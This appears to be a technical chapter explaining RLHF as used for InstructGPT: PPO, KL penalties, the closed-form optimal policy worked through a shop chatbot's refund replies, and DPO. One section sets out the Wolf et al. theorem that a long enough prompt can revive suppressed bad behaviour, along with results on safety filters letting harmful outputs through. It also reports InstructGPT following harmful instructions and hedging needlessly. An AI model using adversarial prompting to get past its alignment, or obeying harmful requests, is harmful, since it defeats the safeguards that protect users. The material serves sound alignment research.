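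The reinforcement learning algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017. In each round, the policy generates a batch of 512 responses. A second network, the value function, estimates at each token how much reward the rest of the response will bring. If the outcome is better than this estimate, the token has a positive advantage and the algorithm makes it more probable in that context; if it is worse, the advantage is negative and the token becomes less probable.

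PPO also discourages large changes in a single round. Let $A_t$ be the advantage of token $t$, and let $\rho_t$ be its new probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the response. For each token, the algorithm maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\, A_t\big)$$

where "clip" replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2. If a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.5, raising it to 0.6 improves the objective, but raising it further does not. The next round starts from the new probabilities, though, so over hundreds of rounds the policy can still move a long way.

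The reward model scores a response only once it is complete. Suppose the shop's chatbot writes, "That's past our 30-day limit, but I'll arrange a refund for you today." The first half is correct and the second is a false promise, but the reward model gives the whole reply one score. If that score is high because the reply is friendly, PPO will tend to make the false promise more probable along with the rest. The value function spreads the credit over the tokens, but it is trained on the same scores, which don't identify the clause that broke the policy.

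### The full objective

The complete training objective combines the reward with two further terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\phi}\left[ r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[ \log \pi_\phi(x) \big]$$

Here $\pi_\phi$ is the policy being trained and $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$ is the reference policy. The first bracketed expression is the reward minus a penalty for making a response more probable than the reference policy does. The average of the logarithm over responses from $\pi_\phi$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another.

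The software charges this penalty token by token. Because the probability of a response is a product over its tokens, the logarithm of the ratio is a sum:

$$\log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Ouyang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.02. If the trained policy makes each of the 100 tokens in a response twice as probable as before, the penalty is 0.02 × 100 × log 2 = 1.39. The response's score must rise by 1.39 to offset this. When two responses differ by that much, the reward model predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring one 80% of the time.

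Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from settling on a single way of answering, and it keeps responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. The second reason is consistent with the earlier problems in Atari games and simulated robots. Ouyang and colleagues tested several values of $\beta$ and found that people rated the answers poorly both with no penalty and with $\beta = 2$. The best values were around 0.01 and 0.02.

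The last term, the pretraining mix, rewards the policy for assigning a high probability to text from GPT-3's training data. Without it, reinforcement learning made the model worse at several standard tasks. On SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 69.8 when given worked examples in the prompt. After reinforcement learning, the score was 52.0 without the pretraining mix and 69.9 with it. On DROP, a reading test that requires arithmetic, the score fell from 35.3 to 27.8 without the mix and to 33.3 with it. Ouyang and colleagues call such losses an "alignment tax", because a developer who trains a model to do what people want gives up some performance on other tasks.

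On the smallest model, the researchers also tried a stronger KL penalty instead of the pretraining mix, but even raising $\beta$ to 100 times its usual value didn't recover the lost performance. They set the mix's coefficient $\gamma$ to 27.8, which worked for all three model sizes. Labellers liked the answers about as much with the mix as without it. Unless stated otherwise, "InstructGPT" means the version trained with the mix.

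All of these terms are averages, so a rare bad response can have little effect on the objective. Suppose the policy makes a false promise in one of every 10,000 responses, and the reward model correctly scores those responses 5 points lower. Eliminating these promises would raise the expected score by only 0.0005. The policy would produce about 26 such responses in 256,000 episodes, which gives PPO few opportunities to learn from them.

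### What labellers preferred

The main test used prompts from customers whose data had not gone into training. Labellers preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 in 85 ± 3% of comparisons. GPT-3 does better with a few-shot prompt, which begins with a few examples of the desired behaviour, but labellers still preferred InstructGPT 71 ± 4% of the time. They also preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size.

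Some of this improvement comes from the demonstrations rather than the reward. But InstructGPT also won 73.4 ± 2% of the time against the model trained only on demonstrations, so the reward made a substantial difference. The prompts probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, because customers had written them for a model that follows instructions. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the test on prompts written for GPT-3 and got similar results. Contractors who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

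Labellers also found that InstructGPT followed explicit constraints, such as a limit of two paragraphs, more often than GPT-3 and attempted the wrong task less often. On closed-domain tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of outputs, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

The evidence on truthfulness is more mixed. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, human graders found small but significant improvements over GPT-3 for most InstructGPT models, though the smallest did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. Ouyang et al. credit two colleagues with pointing out that the automatic graders had overstated the gains.

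The method required little computation for what it achieved. Reinforcement learning for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation), whereas the original training of GPT-3 took 3,640.

### The same model under different instructions

To measure toxicity, the researchers had the models complete sentences from a dataset called RealToxicityPrompts, choosing more offensive openings than a normal sample would contain. They tried each sentence with no instruction, with an instruction to be respectful, and with an instruction to be as biased and offensive as possible. When asked to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. The automatic toxicity scores for the models with 175 billion parameters were as follows, with higher scores meaning more toxic text:

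| Instruction | GPT-3 | Trained on demonstrations only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be biased and offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

Without an instruction, InstructGPT was no less toxic than GPT-3, and when instructed to write offensive text, it was much more toxic. Human ratings confirmed the results for the respectful instruction and for no instruction. The training had made InstructGPT better at following instructions, which reduced toxicity only when it was instructed to be less toxic.

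The model trained only on demonstrations has the lowest toxicity score in the table, but labellers liked its completions least. Ouyang and colleagues think it may have written very short or degenerate text, which would score low on toxicity but be useless. On tests of social bias, InstructGPT was no better than GPT-3.

While using the model, Ouyang and colleagues also noticed that it sometimes accepted false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, including that a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. The researchers suspect that the model had not learned to handle false premises because few training prompts contained them.

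Another fault was that InstructGPT hedged even when the answer was fairly clear. When asked what happens to a pumpkin hit by a cannonball at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and then listed possibilities. Ouyang et al. had told labellers to reward answers that admit uncertainty. They suspect that labellers therefore favoured hedging and that the reward model learned to score hedged answers higher, which led the policy to hedge.

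InstructGPT could follow instructions in languages other than English, though these were rare in the training data, but it often replied in English. It was also less reliable on prompts with several constraints, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. This is compatible with its better record on constraints overall, since a model that satisfies each of three independent constraints 90% of the time satisfies all three only 73% of the time.

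These examples show that the failures happen. The researchers picked the prompts to illustrate particular faults and did not measure how often the failures occur.

### Helpfulness in training, harmlessness in evaluation

A labeller comparing two responses sometimes has to choose between one that does what the user asked and one that avoids harm. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases during the final evaluations, because that was what the researchers really cared about.

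The reward model therefore learned from rankings whose priorities differed from those of the final test. This probably helps explain the toxicity results, since rewarding a model for doing what users ask does little to teach it to refuse requests for offensive text. The researchers left refusals to later work. They point out that harm depends on context, since someone might want toxic text to train a filter, and that a model trained to refuse may also turn down innocent requests.

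Labellers also saw only the prompt and the responses, not the setting in which a customer would use them. Someone ranking replies for the shop's chatbot would not know the shop's refund policy unless the prompt mentioned it.

In their list of limitations, Ouyang and colleagues write that the models are "neither fully aligned nor fully safe". They report that InstructGPT still made up facts and produced toxic or biased text, as well as unrequested sexual and violent content. They suggest that its greatest limitation may be that it usually followed the user's instruction even when this could cause real-world harm.

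Ouyang and colleagues also specify whose preferences the model learned. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions and settled unclear cases, and the customers came from a waiting list that had begun with OpenAI employees. Ouyang and colleagues claim only that the method can fit a model to a specific group's preferences for a specific application, not that this was the right group.

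### Preference data in 2026

The InstructGPT models are now several generations old, so their 21% rate of made-up information does not show how often current systems make things up. Developers still use preference data but combine it with other kinds of feedback.

One of these is the verifiable reward, which a program computes by checking, say, whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning for language models, recommends making a task verifiable whenever possible. A program gives the same score every time with almost no compute, whereas a learned reward model is an approximation with errors that the policy can exploit. Programs mostly cannot check open-ended helpfulness, so developers still need learned rewards for it. A program could check the shop chatbot's refund decision against the purchase date, but it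 could not judge whether the reply was kind.

The Chinese company StepFun describes such a combination in the report on its model *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026). Each prompt with a verifiable answer has its own checker. For science and mathematics, StepFun found that using a model as the checker gave results 2.0% better on average than using a rule-based program. For tasks without a verifiable answer, a language model compares each response with a fixed reference response and estimates how likely it is to be better. StepFun trained this grader on preference pairs, with a loss similar to the one for InstructGPT's reward model, and made the grader penalise excessive length. Using an AI grader therefore does not remove the dependence on preference data, because the grader may have been trained on it.

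Anthropic also uses written principles. After pretraining, it trains Claude Sonnet 5 to behave in line with the values in a document called Claude's constitution, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). The company also employs crowd workers for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Its *Training Data Summary* (2026) for another model, Claude Opus 5, lists preference data used during reinforcement learning. Anthropic evidently still uses human comparisons, but its description of Sonnet 5's training names no algorithm, so one cannot tell whether it still fits a separate reward model and optimises it with PPO, as OpenAI did in 2022.

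## How reward changes the probability of each output

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT to maximize reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the reference policy. If we leave out their pretraining mix, a short formula describes the policy that best balances reward against the penalty. The formula gives a probability for every output, including those a developer wants to forbid.

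### The best balance of reward and penalty

For a single prompt $x$, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the best policy step by step. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so any gain for one output comes at the expense of others. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one output to another no longer helps, which means that the slope of the objective is the same number $\lambda$ for every output:

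$$r(x,y) - \beta - \beta \log \pi(y \mid x) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) = \lambda$$

Solving for $\pi$ and choosing $\lambda$ so that the probabilities add up to 1 gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy therefore multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divides the results by $Z(x)$ so that they sum to 1. Fan assumes that β is positive, that rewards have an upper limit, and that the policy produces only outputs the reference policy can also produce. The objective is strictly concave, so this policy is the only optimum. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the policy unchanged, because it multiplies $Z(x)$ and each weighted probability by the same factor. A learned reward has no fixed zero point, but for this reason that does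 not affect the best policy. DPO starts from this formula and benefits from the same cancellation.

Suppose the shop's chatbot has only three possible replies to the question about returning a kettle after 45 days. The third breaks the shop's policy, and the reward model correctly gives it a low score.

| Reply | Reference probability | Reward | Weight at β = 1 | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
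| "No, it's too late." | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 × e¹ = 1.903 | 0.470 |
| "No, I'm sorry, our limit is 30 days." | 0.29 | 2 | 0.29 × e² = 2.143 | 0.530 |
| "Yes, just bring the receipt." | 0.01 | −3 | 0.01 × e⁻³ = 0.000498 | 0.000123 |

The weights add up to 4.046, and dividing each weight by this total gives the last column. The false promise is 81 times less likely than before, but it would still appear about 123 times in a million samples.

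The false promise keeps some probability because of the penalty. The kind refusal has become more probable than in the reference policy, so the penalty subtracts 0.60 from its reward of 2, leaving 1.40. The false promise has become much less probable, so its penalty is negative and adds 4.40 to its reward of −3, which also gives 1.40. This bonus grows without limit as an output's probability approaches zero, so it can offset any finite low reward if the probability is small enough. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, points out that the combined reward therefore depends on the policy itself, unlike the reward in standard reinforcement learning.

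Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as an application of Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and the best policy is the posterior. If β is 1 and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, the best policy is the reference policy conditioned on the text being inoffensive. They also show that maximising the objective amounts to minimising the divergence from the best policy. In full,

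$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The second term is the amount by which any other policy scores below the best one. A chatbot that never made the false promise, and gave the two refusals in the same proportion as the best policy, would score only 0.000123 points lower. Training on this objective therefore barely favours a policy that makes 123 false promises in a million replies over one that makes none.

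### From a score for the whole reply to the next token

The reward model scores complete replies, but a language model writes one token at a time. To see what the formula implies for a single token, let $s$ be the text so far, and let $W(s)$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over all the ways in which the reference policy might complete it. Under the best policy, the replies that begin with $s$ have a total probability of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(s \mid x)\,W(s)/Z(x)$. Dividing the total for $s$ followed by a token $a$ by the total for $s$ alone gives

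$$\pi^*(a \mid x, s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x, s)\, \frac{W(s,a)}{W(s)}$$

A token becomes more probable if the replies it leads to have a higher average exponentiated reward than all the replies that were possible before it. At β = 1, this average is 4.09 for replies that start with "No", 0.05 for those that start with "Yes", and 4.05 overall. The probability of starting with "No" rises from 0.99 to 0.99988, and the probability of continuing with the kind version after "No" rises from 0.29 to 0.53.

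Taking the exponential before the average gives high rewards more influence than low ones. In a different set of replies, for example, "No" always leads to a reward of 1, while "I" leads half the time to "I'm sorry, our limit is 30 days", with a reward of 3, and half the time to the false promise "I can refund that", with a reward of −3. The average reward after "I" is 0, lower than after "No". But the average exponentiated reward is 10.07 after "I" and only 2.72 after "No", so the best policy favours "I". This policy rarely makes the false promise, because it also reduces the probability of that promise after "I" from 0.5 to 0.0025. A network that had learned to start with "I" but not to avoid the false promise afterwards would make that promise more often than before training.

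The formula reduces a token's probability to zero only if $W(s,a)$ is zero, and with finite rewards it never is.

### Strong and weak penalties

The strength of the penalty determines how far the best policy moves from the reference policy. The three replies about the kettle have these probabilities:

| | Curt refusal | Kind refusal | False promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
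| β = 10 | 0.681 | 0.312 | 0.0065 |
| β = 1 | 0.470 | 0.530 | 0.000123 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.246 | 0.754 | 0.0000012 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.00011 | 0.99989 | 7 × 10⁻²⁴ |

When β is very large, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to 1 for every reply and the best policy is almost the same as the reference policy. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the reply with the highest reward. If several replies tie for the highest reward, they share the probability in proportion to their reference probabilities.

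With no penalty, the best policy produces only the highest-scoring output. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. Even with a perfect reward and enough exploration during training, the policy would write the same poem for everyone who asks for one. Researchers have reported less fluent, less varied and more repetitive text in translation, summarisation, story writing, dialogue and code generation.

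Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to keep a full distribution even for a task such as translation, where one could argue that only the best output matters. The distribution shows how uncertain the model is, and the single most probable output is often poor. They conclude that the method owes its success to the penalty, since reinforcement learning without it degenerates, while some methods that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning work well. They call their account preliminary, and it does not yet explain, for example, why reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during training.

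In this example, collapse removes both the false promise and the curt refusal, although the shop's policy permits the refusal. If graders had liked the false promise best, a collapsed model would make it every time.

### Reweighting and exclusion

Some requirements are absolute. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never swear but is otherwise free to behave as before. They define its target distribution, following earlier work by Khalifa and colleagues, as

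$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, b(x,y)}{Z(x)}$$

where $b$ is 1 for a permitted output and 0 for a forbidden one. (The paper prints the two values the wrong way round, but its explanation makes clear that texts with swear words should get probability zero.)

For the kettle, this gives the curt refusal a probability of 0.707, the kind refusal 0.293 and the false promise exactly 0. The curt refusal remains much more likely than the kind one because $b$ doesn't rank the permitted replies. A developer who wanted to rank them as well as exclude the false promise could multiply by both $b$ and $e^{r/\beta}$, which at β = 1 gives 0.470, 0.530 and 0. The probabilities of the two refusals are then the same as before to three decimal places, so ordinary tests of quality may not distinguish the two methods, even though only one rules out the false promise.

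Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, call a training method support-preserving if every output that was possible before training remains possible afterwards. They count RLHF and DPO as support-preserving, provided that no step sets a probability to exactly zero. Their first theorem states that such methods cannot produce the "ideal eliminator", the distribution with all harmful outputs removed, because a positive probability multiplied by a positive factor is still positive.

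A softmax network can only approach a probability of exactly zero, so training cannot reach a target distribution that contains exact zeros. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between defining the desired distribution and approximating it, and note that the target may lie outside what a network can represent. Software that discards forbidden replies and samples again can match the target exactly, but only if it recognises every forbidden reply. A later section covers such methods.

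### Testing the argument that forbidden outputs stay possible

The case against an absolute guarantee has three premises:

1. The reference policy gives the forbidden output a probability above zero.
2. The learned reward for that output is finite.
3. Training produces the best policy for the objective, which only reweights the reference policy.

If all three are true, the trained policy also gives the forbidden output a probability above zero. Each of them is open to challenge.

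In exact arithmetic, a softmax policy gives every output a probability above zero. In practice, sampling rules that keep only the most likely tokens give all other tokens zero probability. Rounding can also produce zeros, because the 32-bit numbers that computers commonly use turn anything much below 10⁻⁴⁵ into zero. Both remove outputs because they are improbable, so they may remove a correct reply in unusual words but leave a false promise possible whenever the wording of the question makes its tokens likely enough.

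A reward of minus infinity would make the second premise false. Fan allows such a reward, requiring only that rewards have an upper limit, and Korbak and colleagues let rewards range from minus infinity to zero. In their example, the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. A text that is certain to be offensive therefore has a reward of minus infinity and a weight of $e^{-\infty} = 0$, so the formula excludes it completely.

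In practice, human comparisons do not produce a reward of minus infinity, because training stops at a finite score even for an output that loses every comparison. A developer would have to add the infinite penalty as a separate rule. Ordinary reinforcement learning could not use it directly, because every softmax policy would have an average reward of minus infinity and none would score better than another. A large finite penalty avoids this problem but leaves the output's probability above zero. With a reward of −100 instead of −3, the false promise would have a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶ at β = 1.

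The third premise is the least realistic. Fan notes that PPO and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation, a variant of PPO that scores each response relative to others to the same prompt) optimise approximations to the objective and need not reach the best policy. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) provides a way to measure the shortfall by describing the highest average reward that any policy can achieve at a given KL divergence. Developers can estimate this limit from the reference policy before training. For the kettle at β = 1, the average reward rises from 1.25 to 1.53 at a divergence of 0.13, and no policy can achieve a higher average reward at that divergence. The paper compares PPO, GRPO and best-of-N sampling with the limit on a safety task and a summarisation task. Best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with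 the highest reward, came close to the limit.

However, a policy can come close to the limit and still differ greatly from the best policy on rare outputs. If the chatbot draws four replies and keeps the best, it gives the curt refusal with probability 0.254 and the kind one with probability 0.746. The best policy at β = 0.5 has almost the same probabilities, and both methods give an average reward of about 1.75. But best-of-four sampling makes the false promise only if all four draws are false promises, which has probability 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million. The best policy makes it more than 100 times as often.

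The rate in a real system could therefore be much higher or much lower than the 123 cases in a million. At the value Ouyang and colleagues used, β = 0.02, the formula gives the false promise a probability of about 10⁻¹¹⁰. InstructGPT nevertheless made up facts and wrote toxic text quite often, so its reward model must have failed to score such outputs low enough, or training must have stopped well short of the best policy, or both. A later section covers errors in the reward.

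The forbidden output is still possible even if we reject the third premise. However PPO changes the network's weights, the last step is still a softmax, which gives every token a nonzero probability. The formula explains how reward changes probabilities, but the conclusion does not depend on it.

A more practical objection is that the conclusion is correct but doesn't matter. At β = 0.5, the chatbot would make the false promise 1.2 times in a million replies, which most shops could easily afford. Lowering the reward by a further 2.3β divides the probability by ten, so in principle a developer can make it as small as needed.

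This is a good reply when the harm is modest and a stated probability is enough, but it is harder to defend when the rate has to be extremely low. A rate of one in a billion at β = 1 would require a reward of −14.7 for the false promise, 16.7 points below the kind refusal. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would then choose the false promise over the kind refusal about once in 18 million comparisons. No collection of human comparisons is large or clean enough to establish this, since people click on the wrong answer far more often than that. At β = 0.5, a reward of −6.5 would be enough, but lowering β also moves the policy towards collapse.

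The calculation also covers only one prompt. If a customer words the question differently, the reference probability changes and the reward may change too, so a tiny probability for one prompt does not limit the probability for another.

### Prompts that bring back a suppressed behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a theorem about how much a prompt can change. They treat the model's distribution over text as a mixture of two components:

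$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

Here $P_-$ behaves badly in some respect, $P_+$ behaves well, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad component before any prompt. Training reduces $\alpha$. By the theorem, if $\alpha$ is above zero, however small, some prompt will make the whole model behave almost as badly as $P_-$.

The reason is again Bayes' rule. After a prompt $s$, the odds that the text comes from the bad component are

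$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \cdot \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

Text that is much more typical of $P_-$ than of $P_+$ raises these odds. If $\alpha$ is one in a million and each sentence multiplies the odds by 100, the odds are about even after three sentences and about 100 to 1 after four.

Wolf and colleagues give every sentence a behaviour score between −1 and 1 and make two assumptions about the mixture. First, $P_-$ stays distinguishable from $P_+$: however much text one has already sampled from $P_-$, the average KL divergence between the two components' next sentences remains above a fixed number $d$. Second, $P_-$ has an average score of at most $\gamma$, a negative number, after any prompt whatsoever. Then for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a prompt of length

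$$\frac{1}{d}\left( \log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4 \right)$$

in sentences, after which the model's average score is below $\gamma + \varepsilon$.

The logarithm limits what further training can achieve. Making the bad component a million times rarer lengthens the prompt by only $13.8/d$ sentences. In experiments with Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated $\log(1/\alpha)$ at 18 to 30 and $d$ at 5 to 20, so the extra length would be less than three sentences. Nobody can extract the two components from a real model, so these estimates come from models trained separately to stand in for them. The estimates also cover only two traits, agreeableness and opposition to immigration.

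Some common precautions increase the length of the prompt needed to produce the bad behaviour, but do not rule it out. Choosing the best of $n$ responses adds $\log(n)/d$ sentences to that length. Under further assumptions, fixed instructions placed before the user's text also increase it, as do the model's own well-behaved replies earlier in a conversation. Restricting sampling to likely tokens does not prevent the bad behaviour, because the prompt has already made it likely.

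The theorem's strong assumption is that the bad component of the mixture stays bad whatever text it is given. Treating the model as a mixture assumes little, since any distribution can be split into parts, for example by the sources of the training text. If a model returns to good behaviour however much bad text comes before, it has no such bad component, and the theorem does not apply to it. A positive probability for one false promise does not show that a model has such a component, because a softmax policy also gives positive probability to bad outputs that don't belong to any lasting pattern of bad behaviour.

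Wolf and colleagues discuss several of these limits. They score only the next sentence, whereas people usually judge whole replies, and they leave to future work the question of whether real models divide into components in this way. They also note that a limit on prompt length could in theory protect a well-trained model. However, their estimate of $d$ was five times as high for a model trained with RLHF as for one trained without it, and they conjecture that RLHF may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier for a prompt to single out.

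Later work has mostly clarified where the theorem applies. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) published the peer-reviewed version under the same title and still claim the result only within their framework. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024) examines a way around it. Steering adds a vector to the model's internal representations as it runs, so the prompt is no longer the only influence on a finished model. Under the paper's assumptions, steering can guarantee good behaviour, but it makes the model less helpful. The gain in alignment grows in proportion to the vector's size, while the loss of helpfulness grows with its square, so small amounts of steering are the most efficient.

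Dutt and colleagues extend the pessimistic argument to models with a safety filter. They argue that if training preserves support and the filter can query the model only a limited number of times per prompt, some harmful outputs will get through. One of their proofs uses cryptography to construct harmful outputs that no efficient filter can recognise. A refund promise is not such an output, because software can check it against the purchase date. The claim also does not apply to a filter that can replace every answer with a fixed reply such as "Please ask at the till".

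In Dutt and colleagues' experiments, harmful outputs became less common but never disappeared as the filters made more queries. For the largest model, with a filter that chose the least risky of several answers, the rate on adversarial prompts was 24% with one query, 12% with 16 and 9% with 64. They interpret this as a floor, although the rate was still falling at the largest number of queries they tried. A program labelled the outputs mainly by keywords, so some of the remaining 9% may have been harmless. They acknowledge that the results do not show alignment to be impossible. Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of the theory of language models, list the mathematical bounds of safety guarantees among the field's open challenges.

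## Training on preference pairs without a separate reward model

If the reward is known, the formula for the best policy gives the probability of every output. Rearranging the formula gives the reward in terms of the best policy and the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues used this fact in *Direct Preference Optimization* to train a language model on preference pairs with a single loss, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

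### From the best policy back to the reward

The best policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divides by $Z(x)$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The first term needs only two probabilities, which are easy to compute. The second is a problem, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt. It therefore cancels when we subtract the reward of the rejected response $y_l$ from the reward of the preferred response $y_w$:

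$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

The right-hand side no longer contains a reward. DPO replaces the unknown best policy with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$. Each response then has an implicit reward, $\hat{r}(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, which is positive if training has made the response more probable and negative if it has made it less probable. DPO adjusts the policy to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible:

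$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[ \log \sigma\big( \hat{r}(x,y_w) - \hat{r}(x,y_l) \big) \Big]$$

This is the loss that RLHF uses to fit a reward model, with the implicit reward in place of the reward model's score.

In the earlier example of the shop's chatbot, the curt refusal, the kind refusal and the false promise had rewards of 1, 2 and −3. At β = 1, their implicit rewards under the best policy are −0.40, 0.60 and −4.40. Each is the original reward minus $\log Z(x)$, which is 1.40 here. Subtracting the same number from every reward doesn't change the predicted choices. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, subtracting a suitable constant for each prompt turns any reward that fits the Bradley–Terry model into the implicit reward of some policy. The constant sets the zero point of the implicit reward, but zero means only that a response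 is as probable as it was before training.

For a single pair, the gradient of the loss is

$$-\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat{r}(x,y_l) - \hat{r}(x,y_w)\big)\, \big[ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \big]$$

Training moves against the gradient, so the bracket pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected one down. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ is the probability that the current policy, read as a reward model, assigns to the wrong choice. It starts at 0.5 for every pair, because both implicit rewards are zero, and falls to about 0.05 once the preferred response's implicit reward is 3 points higher, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little further influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this factor.

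### When DPO and RLHF have the same optimum

Leaving aside the pretraining mix, DPO and RLHF lead to the same policy under these conditions:

- People's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with finite rewards, and there are enough comparisons to determine the choice probabilities.
- The comparisons link all the responses to a prompt, directly or through a chain of other responses.
- The reference policy gives each of these responses a probability above zero.
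- The policy network can represent the best policy, and the reward model can represent the reward.
- Both methods use the same reference policy and the same β, and training reaches the optimum.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires the second condition for extending results about pairs to the whole policy. If people compare only the two refusals, the data determine how probable each should be relative to the other, but not how probable the false promise should be.

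The derivation of DPO assumes that the policy can be any function, but in practice developers constrain it by stopping training early or penalising large weights. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) proves that the substitution DPO relies on no longer strictly holds under such constraints. If the network cannot reach the best policy, RLHF trains it towards the reachable policy with the best balance of reward and penalty on its own outputs, while DPO trains it towards the one that best predicts the choices in the dataset.

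### Simpler training and its results

The case for DPO is mainly practical. PPO, as Ouyang and colleagues used it, needs the policy, the reference policy, a reward model and a value function, and generates new text throughout training. DPO needs only the policy and the reference policy, and trains on a fixed dataset much like supervised fine-tuning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* lists lower complexity and more stable training as DPO's advantages.

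Rafailov and colleagues first tested DPO on writing positive film reviews, where a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. Across 22 training runs with various methods and settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence. It did better even than PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores. Both methods have the same objective, so this suggests that PPO optimised it poorly.

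"Direct Preference Optimization" also reports results for a model with 6 billion parameters trained to summarise Reddit posts. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best sampling temperature. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, DPO's win rate against the reference summaries was 36% and PPO's was 26%.

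The evidence on dialogue is weaker. Rafailov and colleagues could not get a publicly available PPO model to outperform the base version of Pythia-2.8B, the model they trained with DPO, so they used best-of-128 sampling as a rough substitute for PPO. DPO did about as well as this procedure, which requires much more computation.

Yang and colleagues later measured DPO's effect on Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of conversational answers, DPO raised the model's length-corrected win rate from 13.5% to 25.1%, and on the similar Arena-Hard it raised the win rate from 19.2% to 28.9%. Yang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate DPO's gains. All these results are averages, so they do not show what happened to the probability of any particular output.

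### Probability that moves to other answers

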